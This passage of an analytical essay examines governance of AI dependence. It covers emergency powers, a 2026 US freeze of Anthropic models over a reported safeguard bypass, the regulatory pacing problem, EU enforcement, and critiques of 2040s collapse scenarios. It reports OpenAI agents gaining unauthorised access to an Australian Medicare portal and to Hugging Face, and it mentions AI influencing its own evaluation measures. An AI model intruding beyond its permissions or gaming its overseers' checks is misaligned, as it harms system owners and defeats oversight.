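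Unlawful emergencies were also more common where the legislature had two chambers, and where the second chamber had to approve the declaration. This does not show that a second vote causes abuse, because stricter rules create more ways to break the law, and a count of violations can therefore make a good constitution look bad. Suppose two presidents face the same riot and both declare an emergency with the approval of one chamber. If only one president's constitution requires a second vote, only that president has acted unlawfully.

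The reverse problem, failing to count expansions of executive power, may be worse. Hungary's government repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency provisions to give itself more power and reduce oversight, which made its later emergencies easier to declare lawfully. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a stream of presidential orders in India that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A dataset of unlawful declarations would miss most of this, and even one covering all declared emergencies would miss India's orders.

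Making emergencies harder to declare restrains some governments more than others. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, an earlier paper by Bjørnskov and Voigt, found that when declaring an emergency was easy, governments declared more of them over natural disasters, but they did not declare more over political turmoil. Procedural requirements apparently do little to deter a government that fears for its survival.

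An AI crisis could resemble either kind. If a faulty model stopped hospitals from ordering medicine, the crisis would resemble a flood, and strict requirements might well keep the government from taking unnecessary powers. If protesters were sabotaging data centres, or the government blamed a cyberattack on its domestic opponents, the same requirements would probably restrain it less. The violent conflict over AI that Jedlička predicts is therefore more worrying for democracy than an equally damaging technical accident.

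### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea is the best recent example of people stopping emergency rule. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law. His military command banned political activity, and troops went to the National Assembly and the election commission. Under the plan, only the president could have challenged the new regime.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Within three hours of President Yoon's declaration of martial law, 190 of the Assembly's 300 members had got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and all of them voted to end it. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

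The rule was essential, but it would have been useless if members had been unable to reach the chamber. The Israel Democracy Institute credits the large crowds that came out at once, the efforts of parliamentary staff, and some hesitation among the security forces. If automated gates and drones under the president's sole control had guarded the Assembly, members might have been unable to use their constitutional power. Dependence on AI could therefore weaken an emergency law even if its text stayed the same.

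Dagan and Benvenisty do not treat South Korea as a simple success. They trace its democratic decline back to 2013, under presidents of different parties who increasingly relied on decrees and called their opponents enemies. They thought it was still too early to judge the full consequences of the attempt. But South Korea was the only one of their five countries that V-Dem still classed as a democracy.

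### The June 2026 freeze of Anthropic's models

The US government restricted a leading AI company in June 2026 without declaring an emergency. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, use its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

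Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model. The company had released Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards, to the public only days before. The government believed someone had found a way around those safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), CNN identified Amazon as the partner that had found it. Anthropic called the problem minor and said other companies' models could do the same thing. It also said the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail and that officials had described the method only verbally.

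The Commerce Department's order was an export control, justified on national security grounds, not an emergency measure. Such controls normally rest on a permanent statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and need no declaration of emergency. The distinction was less clear after the previous statute lapsed in 2001, when presidents kept the controls in force for years by renewing a declared emergency. Ghaffary and Eastland write in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to an AI model at all.

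The freeze ended in stages. On 26 June the government allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked closely with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). Neither side explained what technical changes had persuaded the government.

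The short duration is reassuring, but the government kept some of the influence it had gained. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks, and agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved, but it warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default. A temporary order had helped establish an informal approval process that no legislature had voted for, though governments may have good reasons to examine powerful models before their release.

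The freeze is also weak evidence of how a government would stop a model that people depended on. Fable 5 was so new that few organisations could have reorganised their work around it, and its users could return to the model they had used the week before. The interruption was expensive for Anthropic, but it didn't stop hospitals or benefit payments. If the model had been in heavy use for five years, the government might have had to leave it running and take much broader powers over its users.

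The order was fairly extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, even though its legal basis was ordinary. It restricted people because of harm that had not yet happened, and it cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Officials imposed it by private letter, without giving public reasons or holding a vote.

Some human rights lawyers, including Martin Scheinin, think governments should handle crises with their ordinary powers wherever possible, because ordinary powers leave people's rights fully in force. That is good advice when courts and legislatures closely supervise those powers. Export controls let officials act quickly and in private, which is part of why they are useful against a real threat. Yoon's declaration was far more dangerous than the letter to Anthropic, but it was public, and the constitution specified exactly how the Assembly could end it. Anthropic's customers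 had no comparable remedy and could only wait while the company negotiated.

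## Whether governance can keep pace

The American government stopped Anthropic's newest models with a private letter. Governing through published rules, with public reasons and a vote, usually takes much longer, and AI keeps changing in the meantime. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the rules and institutions that govern it.

### Too early or too late

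Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) traces the pacing problem to a 2011 work by the legal scholar Gary Marchant and gives an example from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, covered AI systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and reached 100 million users in two months, which had taken Facebook four and a half years. Legislators then spent the final weeks of negotiations, in December 2023, arguing over models that the Commission had not anticipated in its draft.

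Waiting to regulate can be sensible. The American Academy of Actuaries points out that regulators who write rules as soon as an invention appears may waste their effort, since many inventions fail, or may regulate too much or too little because they don't yet know the risks. But waiting makes a technology harder to control, which is the other half of the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Demos Helsinki notes that by the time regulators act, some early choices may already have become norms.

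The benefits agency with 200 caseworkers faced both problems. When its software was approving only straightforward claims, requiring it to keep enough trained staff would have cost little, but nobody could have shown that the requirement was necessary. After the court's decision, everyone could see the need, but the agency was 240 caseworkers short.

Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, argues that AI worsens the Collingridge dilemma because models change quickly, their workings are opaque, they spread across many sectors and their failures can cascade. Regulators take longer to learn enough about opaque models, and the models' rapid spread leaves less time in which change is easy.

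Some law doesn't need to catch up, because rules on fraud, negligence and computer intrusion already applied to AI when it appeared. The American judge Frank Easterbrook argued in 1996 that general principles of this kind were enough for the internet. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are not enough for AI, because of its opacity, autonomy and systemic risks. General law works best when an identifiable victim can sue somebody, but when a society slowly loses its trained staff, there is no identifiable victim and nobody to sue.

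### How far AI moves while a rule is being written

METR, which tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates, from the UK AI Security Institute and from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, put the doubling time close to four months.

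Suppose a rule takes 24 months from proposal to enforcement and is written for AI systems that can do one-hour tasks. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it would double six times before the rule takes effect, reaching 64 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it would double about 3.4 times, reaching about 11 hours.

Faster lawmaking would help only partly. A legislature that took 12 months instead of 24 would still face 8-fold growth at the faster rate and 3.3-fold growth at the slower one. The AI Act took 64 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. That is just over nine doublings even at the slower rate.

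The pace of AI progress matters more for some rules than for others. A law that applies only to models above some level of capability may soon cover far more models than lawmakers intended. But a duty to report a break-in within three days works equally well whether the intruder is a person or a highly capable AI system.

Task length is also a poor measure of dependence. METR's tasks come mostly from software and have clear success criteria, and a model that fails half the time isn't ready to run a benefits office. More importantly, dependence can grow while the technology stays the same. An agency with 1,000 caseworkers that stops hiring and loses 10 per cent of them each year will have 810 left after 24 months, whether AI has improved 11-fold or 64-fold. A decline this gradual leaves a regulator some time to act, but an agency can also lose its last experts in an afternoon, as the smaller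 agency did when it moved its thirty appeals officers.

Further progress in AI may not deepen a particular dependence on it. If a caseworker spends two hours on each claim, a system that reliably does two-hour tasks can already replace her. A system that does two-week tasks does not make the agency more reliant on AI for that work, though it might also take over the manager's job.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

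The five steps of governance capacity are noticing a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, enforcing the decision and correcting mistakes. An incident in Australia tested all five. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data in a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the events using documents a minister released on 23 November.

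| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gained access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 88 |
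| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident | 92 |

The government failed at the first step, which was to notice the intrusion, and it received no warning until 83 of the 92 days had passed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

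Staff confirmed the weakness and shut the portal within four days of seeing the email. That was reasonably quick, but the portal was easy to shut because it only published statistics and nobody's payments depended on it.

Some of the delay had little to do with the speed of AI, because Services Australia was already slow to handle ordinary data breaches. A national audit had already found that the agency processed only 27 per cent of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

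OpenAI corrected its own conduct faster than the Australian government could change the law. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company would now notify people immediately. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, the week before, OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The federal government was still considering compulsory reporting and planned to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Until that legislation passes, Australia depends largely on companies' willingness to report breaches themselves.

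### Europe's new powers and postponed duties

The EU has gone further in turning concern into enforceable law. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office has a panel of 60 independent experts, and tools for complaints and whistleblowers, to help it notice and understand problems (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

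The EU's AI Office used its investigatory powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal questions to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some questions were about how developers secure, test and monitor their models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

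Asking questions is an early stage of enforcement, and it is less certain how the Commission would handle a serious dispute. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The Commission also faces outside pressure. After it announced a €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price."

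The EU delayed the part of its AI Act that bears most directly on dependence, the rules for high-risk systems. These rules require human oversight and cover, among other uses, AI that helps decide who gets public benefits. They were due to apply in August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

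The postponement gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives public agencies another 16 months to reorganise around systems that the rules don't yet cover. Even once the rules apply, an agency could comply without keeping any staff who can decide a claim from the original documents.

The EU could adapt faster by letting the Commission amend parts of the Act itself. Verfassungsblog explains that such changes avoid the full legislative process, but the European Parliament and member governments can still object or take the power back. This reduces democratic legitimacy somewhat, though much less than an emergency decree would. Slow procedure is only part of the problem. The EU can change its AI law in eight months when enough legislators want to, as it did with the Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which took effect in July 2026.

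### American promises and company pauses

In the United States, the stronger commitments have tended to start later. New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and WXXI News says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the Medicare incident to tell Australia about it, although that incident, an intrusion into a statistics portal, might not meet New York's definition of a safety incident.

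The federal government got commitments sooner by making them voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor may notice problems the public would otherwise never hear about, but nobody can enforce the accord in court if a company ignores the auditor.

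AI companies have acted faster than any legislature. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, and by the end of the month it had reportedly shelved a release planned for October. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

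Companies can pause training because they have the information, the authority and the machines. But they also decide for themselves when it is safe to resume, and pausing training is much easier than withdrawing a model that customers already depend on.

One company cannot make another pause. Wilkinson and colleagues consider binding international rules close to impossible without a crisis. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times column in The Irish Times, similarly argues that governments should certainly try to regulate AI but will probably fail. It calls an agreement between the United States and China the sensible way forward.

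### Governing what nobody can follow

Even with unlimited time, people might not be able to govern a system they could not understand. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability," a rough parity in thinking ability between those who govern and those they govern. His main case is a hypothetical superintelligent AI with a limited role in government, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. He thinks part of the argument also applies to regulators who oversee AI systems.

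Central banks show how oversight normally works across a gap in expertise. Most legislators know less about monetary policy than the bank's governor does, but they can check whether inflation is on target, question her in public and eventually replace her. If she explains herself badly, they can still check the inflation figures and replace her.

Rost argues that these checks stop being independent when the gap becomes too wide. Demanding an explanation, judging the answer and imposing a suitable penalty all require overseers who can assess performance. If overseers can't do that, all three checks fail together.

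Rost distinguishes a system that is opaque from one that is incomprehensible. A system is opaque if people lack the tools to see how it reaches its decisions, and better tools may solve this. It is incomprehensible if people could not follow its reasoning even with full access to it. He thinks government by an incomprehensible system would need a new theory of what makes authority legitimate, because citizens could not assess the reasons for its decisions.

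One possible answer is to judge AI by its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and regulators approve drugs largely on trial evidence. Rost takes this answer seriously but sees two difficulties. A powerful AI system may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, it may also learn to influence the measures people use to judge it.

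Rost also suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge outcomes, and having several AI systems check one another. Cross-checking works only if the systems don't share flaws, and people must still decide which one to trust when their answers differ. Fixed limits require less understanding, because a regulator who cannot follow a model's reasoning can still forbid a power company from giving it control of the grid.

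Rost tests superintelligent government against standards that democratic theorists developed for people, and critics might say this builds his conclusion into his method. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so they don't automatically condemn everything. A more practical objection is that no regulator yet faces a gap as wide as the one he imagines. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated." Australian officials understood it within days of learning about it, so the problem in this case was that they found out late, not that they couldn't understand it.

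### When governments use AI to keep up

AI systems may produce more activity than human regulators can review well before that activity becomes too complex for them to understand. OpenAI found the Medicare incident while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." At one run a minute, checking one billion runs would take more than 9,000 people a year of full-time work. OpenAI used AI models to help with the review, and a government would need to do the same to verify the company's findings.

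Public agencies may also receive more submissions from their own citizens than they can handle. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, that a million AI-written submissions could overwhelm an agency even if each one is coherent and breaks no rules. Checking identities would keep out fake submitters, but officials could no longer treat a long, careful letter as a sign that its sender cared enough to write one.

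*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes the dilemma this creates using the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor," in which the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A country leaves the corridor if the state becomes too weak to protect people or provide basic services (an "absent Leviathan"), or so strong that it suppresses them (a "despotic Leviathan").

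AI could weaken a government's ability to regulate or expand its power to surveil. If companies and criminals use vast numbers of AI agents and the government does not, officials may no longer be able to see what is happening, let alone regulate it. If the government does use AI, it can cheaply watch every camera and read every record. Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, warns that bad actors will "run circles" around governments that move too slowly, but that moving too fast risks harmful surveillance.

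Surveillance could change the effect of laws even if nobody rewrites them. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and police mostly let them. When Tesla's driving software did the same, American regulators could see that it was doing so routinely, and Tesla recalled it in 2022. Bullock and colleagues worry that AI could lead to equally strict enforcement against people, so that laws that are tolerable because officials use discretion would become oppressive. They also see a possible benefit, since legislators might fix badly written laws once everybody had to obey them.

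Government use of AI also creates the dependence that regulators are supposed to prevent. Bullock and colleagues expect many civil servants to supervise AI agents. The caseworkers in the benefits agency moved into that role too, and after some years they could no longer do the work they supervised. If a regulator's inspectors lost their skills in the same way, the regulator would find it hard to order an AI developer to withdraw a model the inspectors used every day.

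Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that a government that buys a frontier model also accepts some of its developer's decisions about how the model should behave. If the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, officials may find that a company has already made a decision they thought was theirs. This will sometimes protect people, for instance when the request is to draw up a list of protesters to arrest, but voters did not choose the developer and can't remove it.

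AI doesn't always make a government faster. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of a tax department that used AI to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms the system identified did not exist, but the department had no clear process for following up, so it acted slowly and inconsistently and did not get much better at stopping fraud. Governments that buy AI without fixing such problems could become more dependent on it and gain new surveillance powers, yet still fail to keep pace.

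How well a government could cope with losing an AI system depends largely on which steps it delegates. If a tax office uses AI only to suggest which returns to examine, and its inspectors still examine them, it can keep collecting taxes without the software, though it would probably catch less fraud. If the system also decides each case and answers the appeals, losing it could stop the office from working altogether.

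### Where regulators caught up

Regulators have sometimes caught up quickly. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating the social network X after its AI tool, Grok, produced sexually explicit manipulated images. The AI Omnibus then banned AI systems that generate such images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, about ten months after the investigation began. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission wrote to Google, Apple and Meta the same day to ask what they were doing about such apps. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's global turnover.

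It is too early to know whether the apps will disappear, and the Commission's guidelines are still in draft. The ban was also unusually easy to pass because the victims were obvious, few politicians wanted to defend the product, and no essential service relied on it. The same legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which many organisations want to use.

Regulators also sometimes have the advantage that a product can be fixed remotely. In the Tesla recall, the company could remove the rolling stops with a software update, without bringing each car to a garage. A developer can correct a faulty AI model for all its users in much the same way, provided the regulator finds the fault and the users can tolerate the change.

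Car safety also offers a reason for hope about Collingridge's dilemma. Americans already relied heavily on cars when Congress passed the first major federal car safety law in 1966, and manufacturers had resisted regulation for years. About 5.5 people died per 100 million miles driven that year, compared with about 1.3 in 2023, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Better roads and medical care contributed to the decline, but so did safety standards, seat belts and laws against drunk driving. Regulators helped make cars much safer without making Americans any less dependent on them. They could likewise reduce AI accidents year after year while the number of people who can manage without AI continues to fall.

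## What long-horizon scenarios assume and what supports them

It will take decades to find out whether people lose the ability to manage without AI. To warn about this now, writers describe a possible future, several of them choosing the 2040s, and work out how the world might get there. Their stories are detailed and sometimes include graphs, so readers can easily mistake them for predictions.

### What a scenario is for

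A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability so that people can check it later, such as "There is a 30 per cent chance that AI will decide half of all benefit claims by 2035." A scenario is a story about how events could unfold, used mainly to test plans. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell, led by Pierre Wack, asked managers to imagine that oil-producing countries would restrict supply and push up the price. The managers could work out whether the company would cope even if they didn't know how likely this was. They had already thought about what to do when the price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74.

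The director of a benefits agency could use a scenario in the same way, by asking what she would do if her AI supplier went bankrupt in 2040. She could decide to keep an up-to-date paper manual without knowing the odds. But to decide whether to keep paying thirty appeals officers she doesn't seem to need, she would have to know whether the danger is likely enough to justify their salaries, which she can't learn from a scenario.

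Scenarios can also narrow the policies people consider. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three manifesto-style texts: one from a research institute that expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance faster, and one from an institute that focuses on AI's present harms. They argue that people who fear extinction favour central control, people who share Andreessen's hopes reject regulation, and some critics of present harms come to see reform as futile. Three texts can illustrate this pattern but can't show how far governments have followed any of them.

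### Four kinds of support

Writers support long-horizon scenarios by extending trends, running simulations, drawing historical analogies and asking experts.

Trends are most reliable over short periods. *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry?* (Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training the largest AI models grows 2.4-fold a year. If one training run cost $1 billion in 2026 and that trend continued, a run in 2040 would cost more than the world now produces in a year, so the trend has to slow before then. Capability might still keep growing, because developers also find cheaper methods. The same paper cites a fall of more than 280-fold in the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 over about two years. Anyone describing 2040 has to guess which of these trends will continue and for how long.

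A simulation calculates what follows from a set of rules, which is useful when too many things interact for anyone to work out the result in their head. It can't show that the rules are right. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025), in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach the technological singularity. The model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources, so it can't show whether a war, a general strike or a court order would stop the process.

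Historical analogies can suggest how something might happen, but their strength depends on how closely the cases resemble each other. Terziyan and colleagues compare human oversight of AI to a centrally planned economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners must fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. Terziyan and colleagues conclude that human supervisors would be a similar bottleneck, and that autonomous AI with the right incentives and layered governance would be less dangerous than AI under flawed human control. However, most buyers in a market are the people whose wants the economy is supposed to satisfy, whereas AI agents could use scattered knowledge very well without satisfying anyone's wants. The analogy therefore gives more reason to think autonomous AI would be efficient than to think it would be safe.

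Expert opinion is the easiest support to collect. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts to answer questions about AI and human resilience, and 386 replied. Of these, 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and important social systems within ten years. Fifty-six per cent thought it would then "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Forty-five per cent expected people to be only a little resilient or not resilient at all to that much change, while about half expected them to be somewhat to very resilient.

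Anderson and Rainie describe this as a non-scientific canvassing of a nonrandom sample. Fewer than one in ten invitees took part, and those who did may have been unusually worried or enthusiastic. The wording also makes the 56 per cent hard to interpret, since a spelling checker influences an email without controlling it. The essay question, reproduced in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, began by stating that AI would probably play a much more significant role in people's lives, so anyone who doubted that had to start by rejecting the question's premise.

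The experts' reasons are more useful than their percentages. Fernando Barrio, who teaches business and law at Queen Mary University of London, expects many people in poorer countries to adopt AI because it is the only service they can get. He predicts that they will learn to phrase their appeals in ways the system accepts and, having no alternative, will come to depend on it. Dependence could plausibly form this way without any loss of skill, and researchers could test this by comparing places that have human alternatives with places that don't.

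### The Perfect Storm of 2040

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024, later published in *Philosophical Studies*), Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any single superintelligent system. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, making society less able to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

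She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "Perfect Storm MISTER." MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants run homes and cities, and fake images and recordings have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the new jobs people expected haven't appeared. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

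Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unable to agree on what is happening, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to trace how a disturbance in one part of a network spreads to others and sometimes returns to worsen the original problem. This helps her explain why separate studies of unemployment, hacking and disinformation could miss a danger that arises when these problems interact. But she chose the figures for jobs and wealth to suit the story and did not calculate them. Her hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, beyond which a small shock has enormous effects, and she leaves their values to other research. She also leaves simulation to future work and says the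 time axis on her graph is purely illustrative. Her scenario, set in 2040, therefore describes a possible route to catastrophe without predicting when it would happen or how likely it is.

The least supported step is that society can't recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Connection explains why a shock would spread, but not why recovery would fail. Most economies recovered from the pandemic, and connected countries can also send one another engineers and spare parts. Dependence on AI might prevent recovery if no country still had people who could run a grid without it, because a blackout could then last long enough to do permanent damage. Her scenario doesn't specify this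 loss of skills.

Jedlička's complaint that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse is mostly fair. Kasirzadeh does expect citizens to resist surveillance, but she expects governments to respond with more of it. Her graph also includes temporary recoveries, though she doesn't explain what would cause them or why they would stop.

### Policy myopia around 2049

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) is set "circa 2049" and assumes that AGI already exists and helps decide what governments notice. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower and larger dangers. In this scenario, AI systems promote whatever attracts attention, so money and staff go to the latest emergency, and analysts who work on prevention leave or get reassigned. Officials then hand more decisions to AI because human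 deliberation looks slow, and fewer people remain who could challenge those decisions. The systems also keep applying their original values, even after people's values have changed.

Sahoo models the loss of human capacity, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change what the AI recommends:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δ × D − α × U)

Here C is capacity, and D is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation. U is 1 in a year when people don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If AI makes every decision and people never practise, capacity therefore falls by 17 per cent a year, from 100 to 83, then to about 69 and 57. A second rule makes D rise as capacity falls, so a fall in capacity leads to further falls.

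Sahoo also assumes a threshold below which an institution can't realistically rebuild its capacity, and reports that institutions cross it after 15 to 20 years. Sahoo gives no value for the threshold in the text, although the timing of the crossing depends heavily on it. If capacity falls by a steady 17 per cent a year, it drops below half in the fourth year, below 10 per cent in the thirteenth and below 5 per cent in the seventeenth. A crossing after 15 to 20 years would put the threshold at roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the original capacity, or somewhat higher if delegation starts lower.

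The paper tests other values of δ and α. With low values, institutions cross the threshold after 40 to 50 years, and with high values, after 8 to 12. The equation guarantees that they cross it every time, though Sahoo treats this as a robust finding. Capacity in the equation can fall or stay level but never rise, so any institution that keeps delegating will eventually cross any threshold above zero.

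If the institution also trains new people every year, adding 5 per cent of its original capacity, capacity stops falling at about 29 per cent of the original, even with the full 17 per cent loss. If training adds 10 per cent a year, capacity levels off at about 59 per cent. Whether an institution ever crosses the threshold then depends on how much it trains and how high the threshold is.

Sahoo argues that institutions wouldn't pay for this training because AI would be cheaper. The argument is serious, and the benefits agency in the earlier example did just that. But it is an argument about budgets, and running the equation adds no evidence for it. The paper also includes a graph in which capacity recovers after sweeping reforms, but the printed equation can't produce that recovery.

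The parameters are poorly supported too. Sahoo cites research in which skills fade by 5 to 15 per cent a month and says that this scales to about 8 to 12 per cent a year, but even 5 per cent a month compounds to 46 per cent a year. Some of the references don't fit the claims they are cited for. For a monthly decline in complex skills, Sahoo cites an article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. For the effects of prison privatisation in Britain, he cites a 1989 book, published three years before Britain's first privately run prison opened. The 8 and 9 per cent figures might still be reasonable guesses, but this evidence doesn't establish them.

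Sahoo's test against real data uses the US federal budget. By the paper's classification, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and never recovered from the financial crisis. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Both percentages imply a total of around $175 billion, so they probably refer to a selected group of programmes. If the classification is sound, the figures suggest that emergencies can crowd out prevention. They don't show that the remaining staff became less capable, and they describe a budget that AGI had no part in allocating.

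Sahoo acknowledges that one country is not enough, that the parameters are uncertain and that real institutions sometimes change suddenly. The paper is most useful for explaining how short-sighted budgeting could lead to dependence, but it doesn't give a reason to expect this by 2049 in particular.

### Two bad futures from Jyväskylä

Terziyan and colleagues, working with the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, ask whether people will become obsolete in industrial decisions. They don't attach a year to their answer. Unusually for this literature, a supplement to their paper lists the assumptions:

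1. AI's cognitive performance is growing faster than people's.
2. People often rely on AI at the expense of their own abilities.
3. They do so at work as well as during their education.
4. Highly capable AI needs autonomy, both to improve itself and to prevent authoritarian governments from misusing it.
5. Because people depend on it, such AI may not steer industry in line with human values.

Two graphs by Terziyan and colleagues show where dependence on AI could lead. In one future, people restrict AI and keep developing their own abilities, but global problems grow faster than people can solve them. In the other, autonomous AI solves the problems while human abilities steadily decline. The researchers explain that they drew the curves to summarise dozens of studies and did not derive them from regression or simulation.

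Researchers have measured the growth of AI's computing power and test scores many times, but the evidence for a decline in human ability is much weaker. The supplement's table lists seven studies for that decline. Three of them examine how people respond to AI advice, including biased or mistaken advice. In one, clinicians diagnosed 73 per cent of cases correctly on their own, 76 per cent with a standard AI model and 62 per cent with a deliberately biased one. The biased model lowered their accuracy by misleading them, not by eroding their skill. Two more studies found that people hand over about half of a tracking task to an algorithm, and around 80 per cent when they believe it is perfect. Handing over work may eventually cause a loss of skill, but these experiments didn't measure that.

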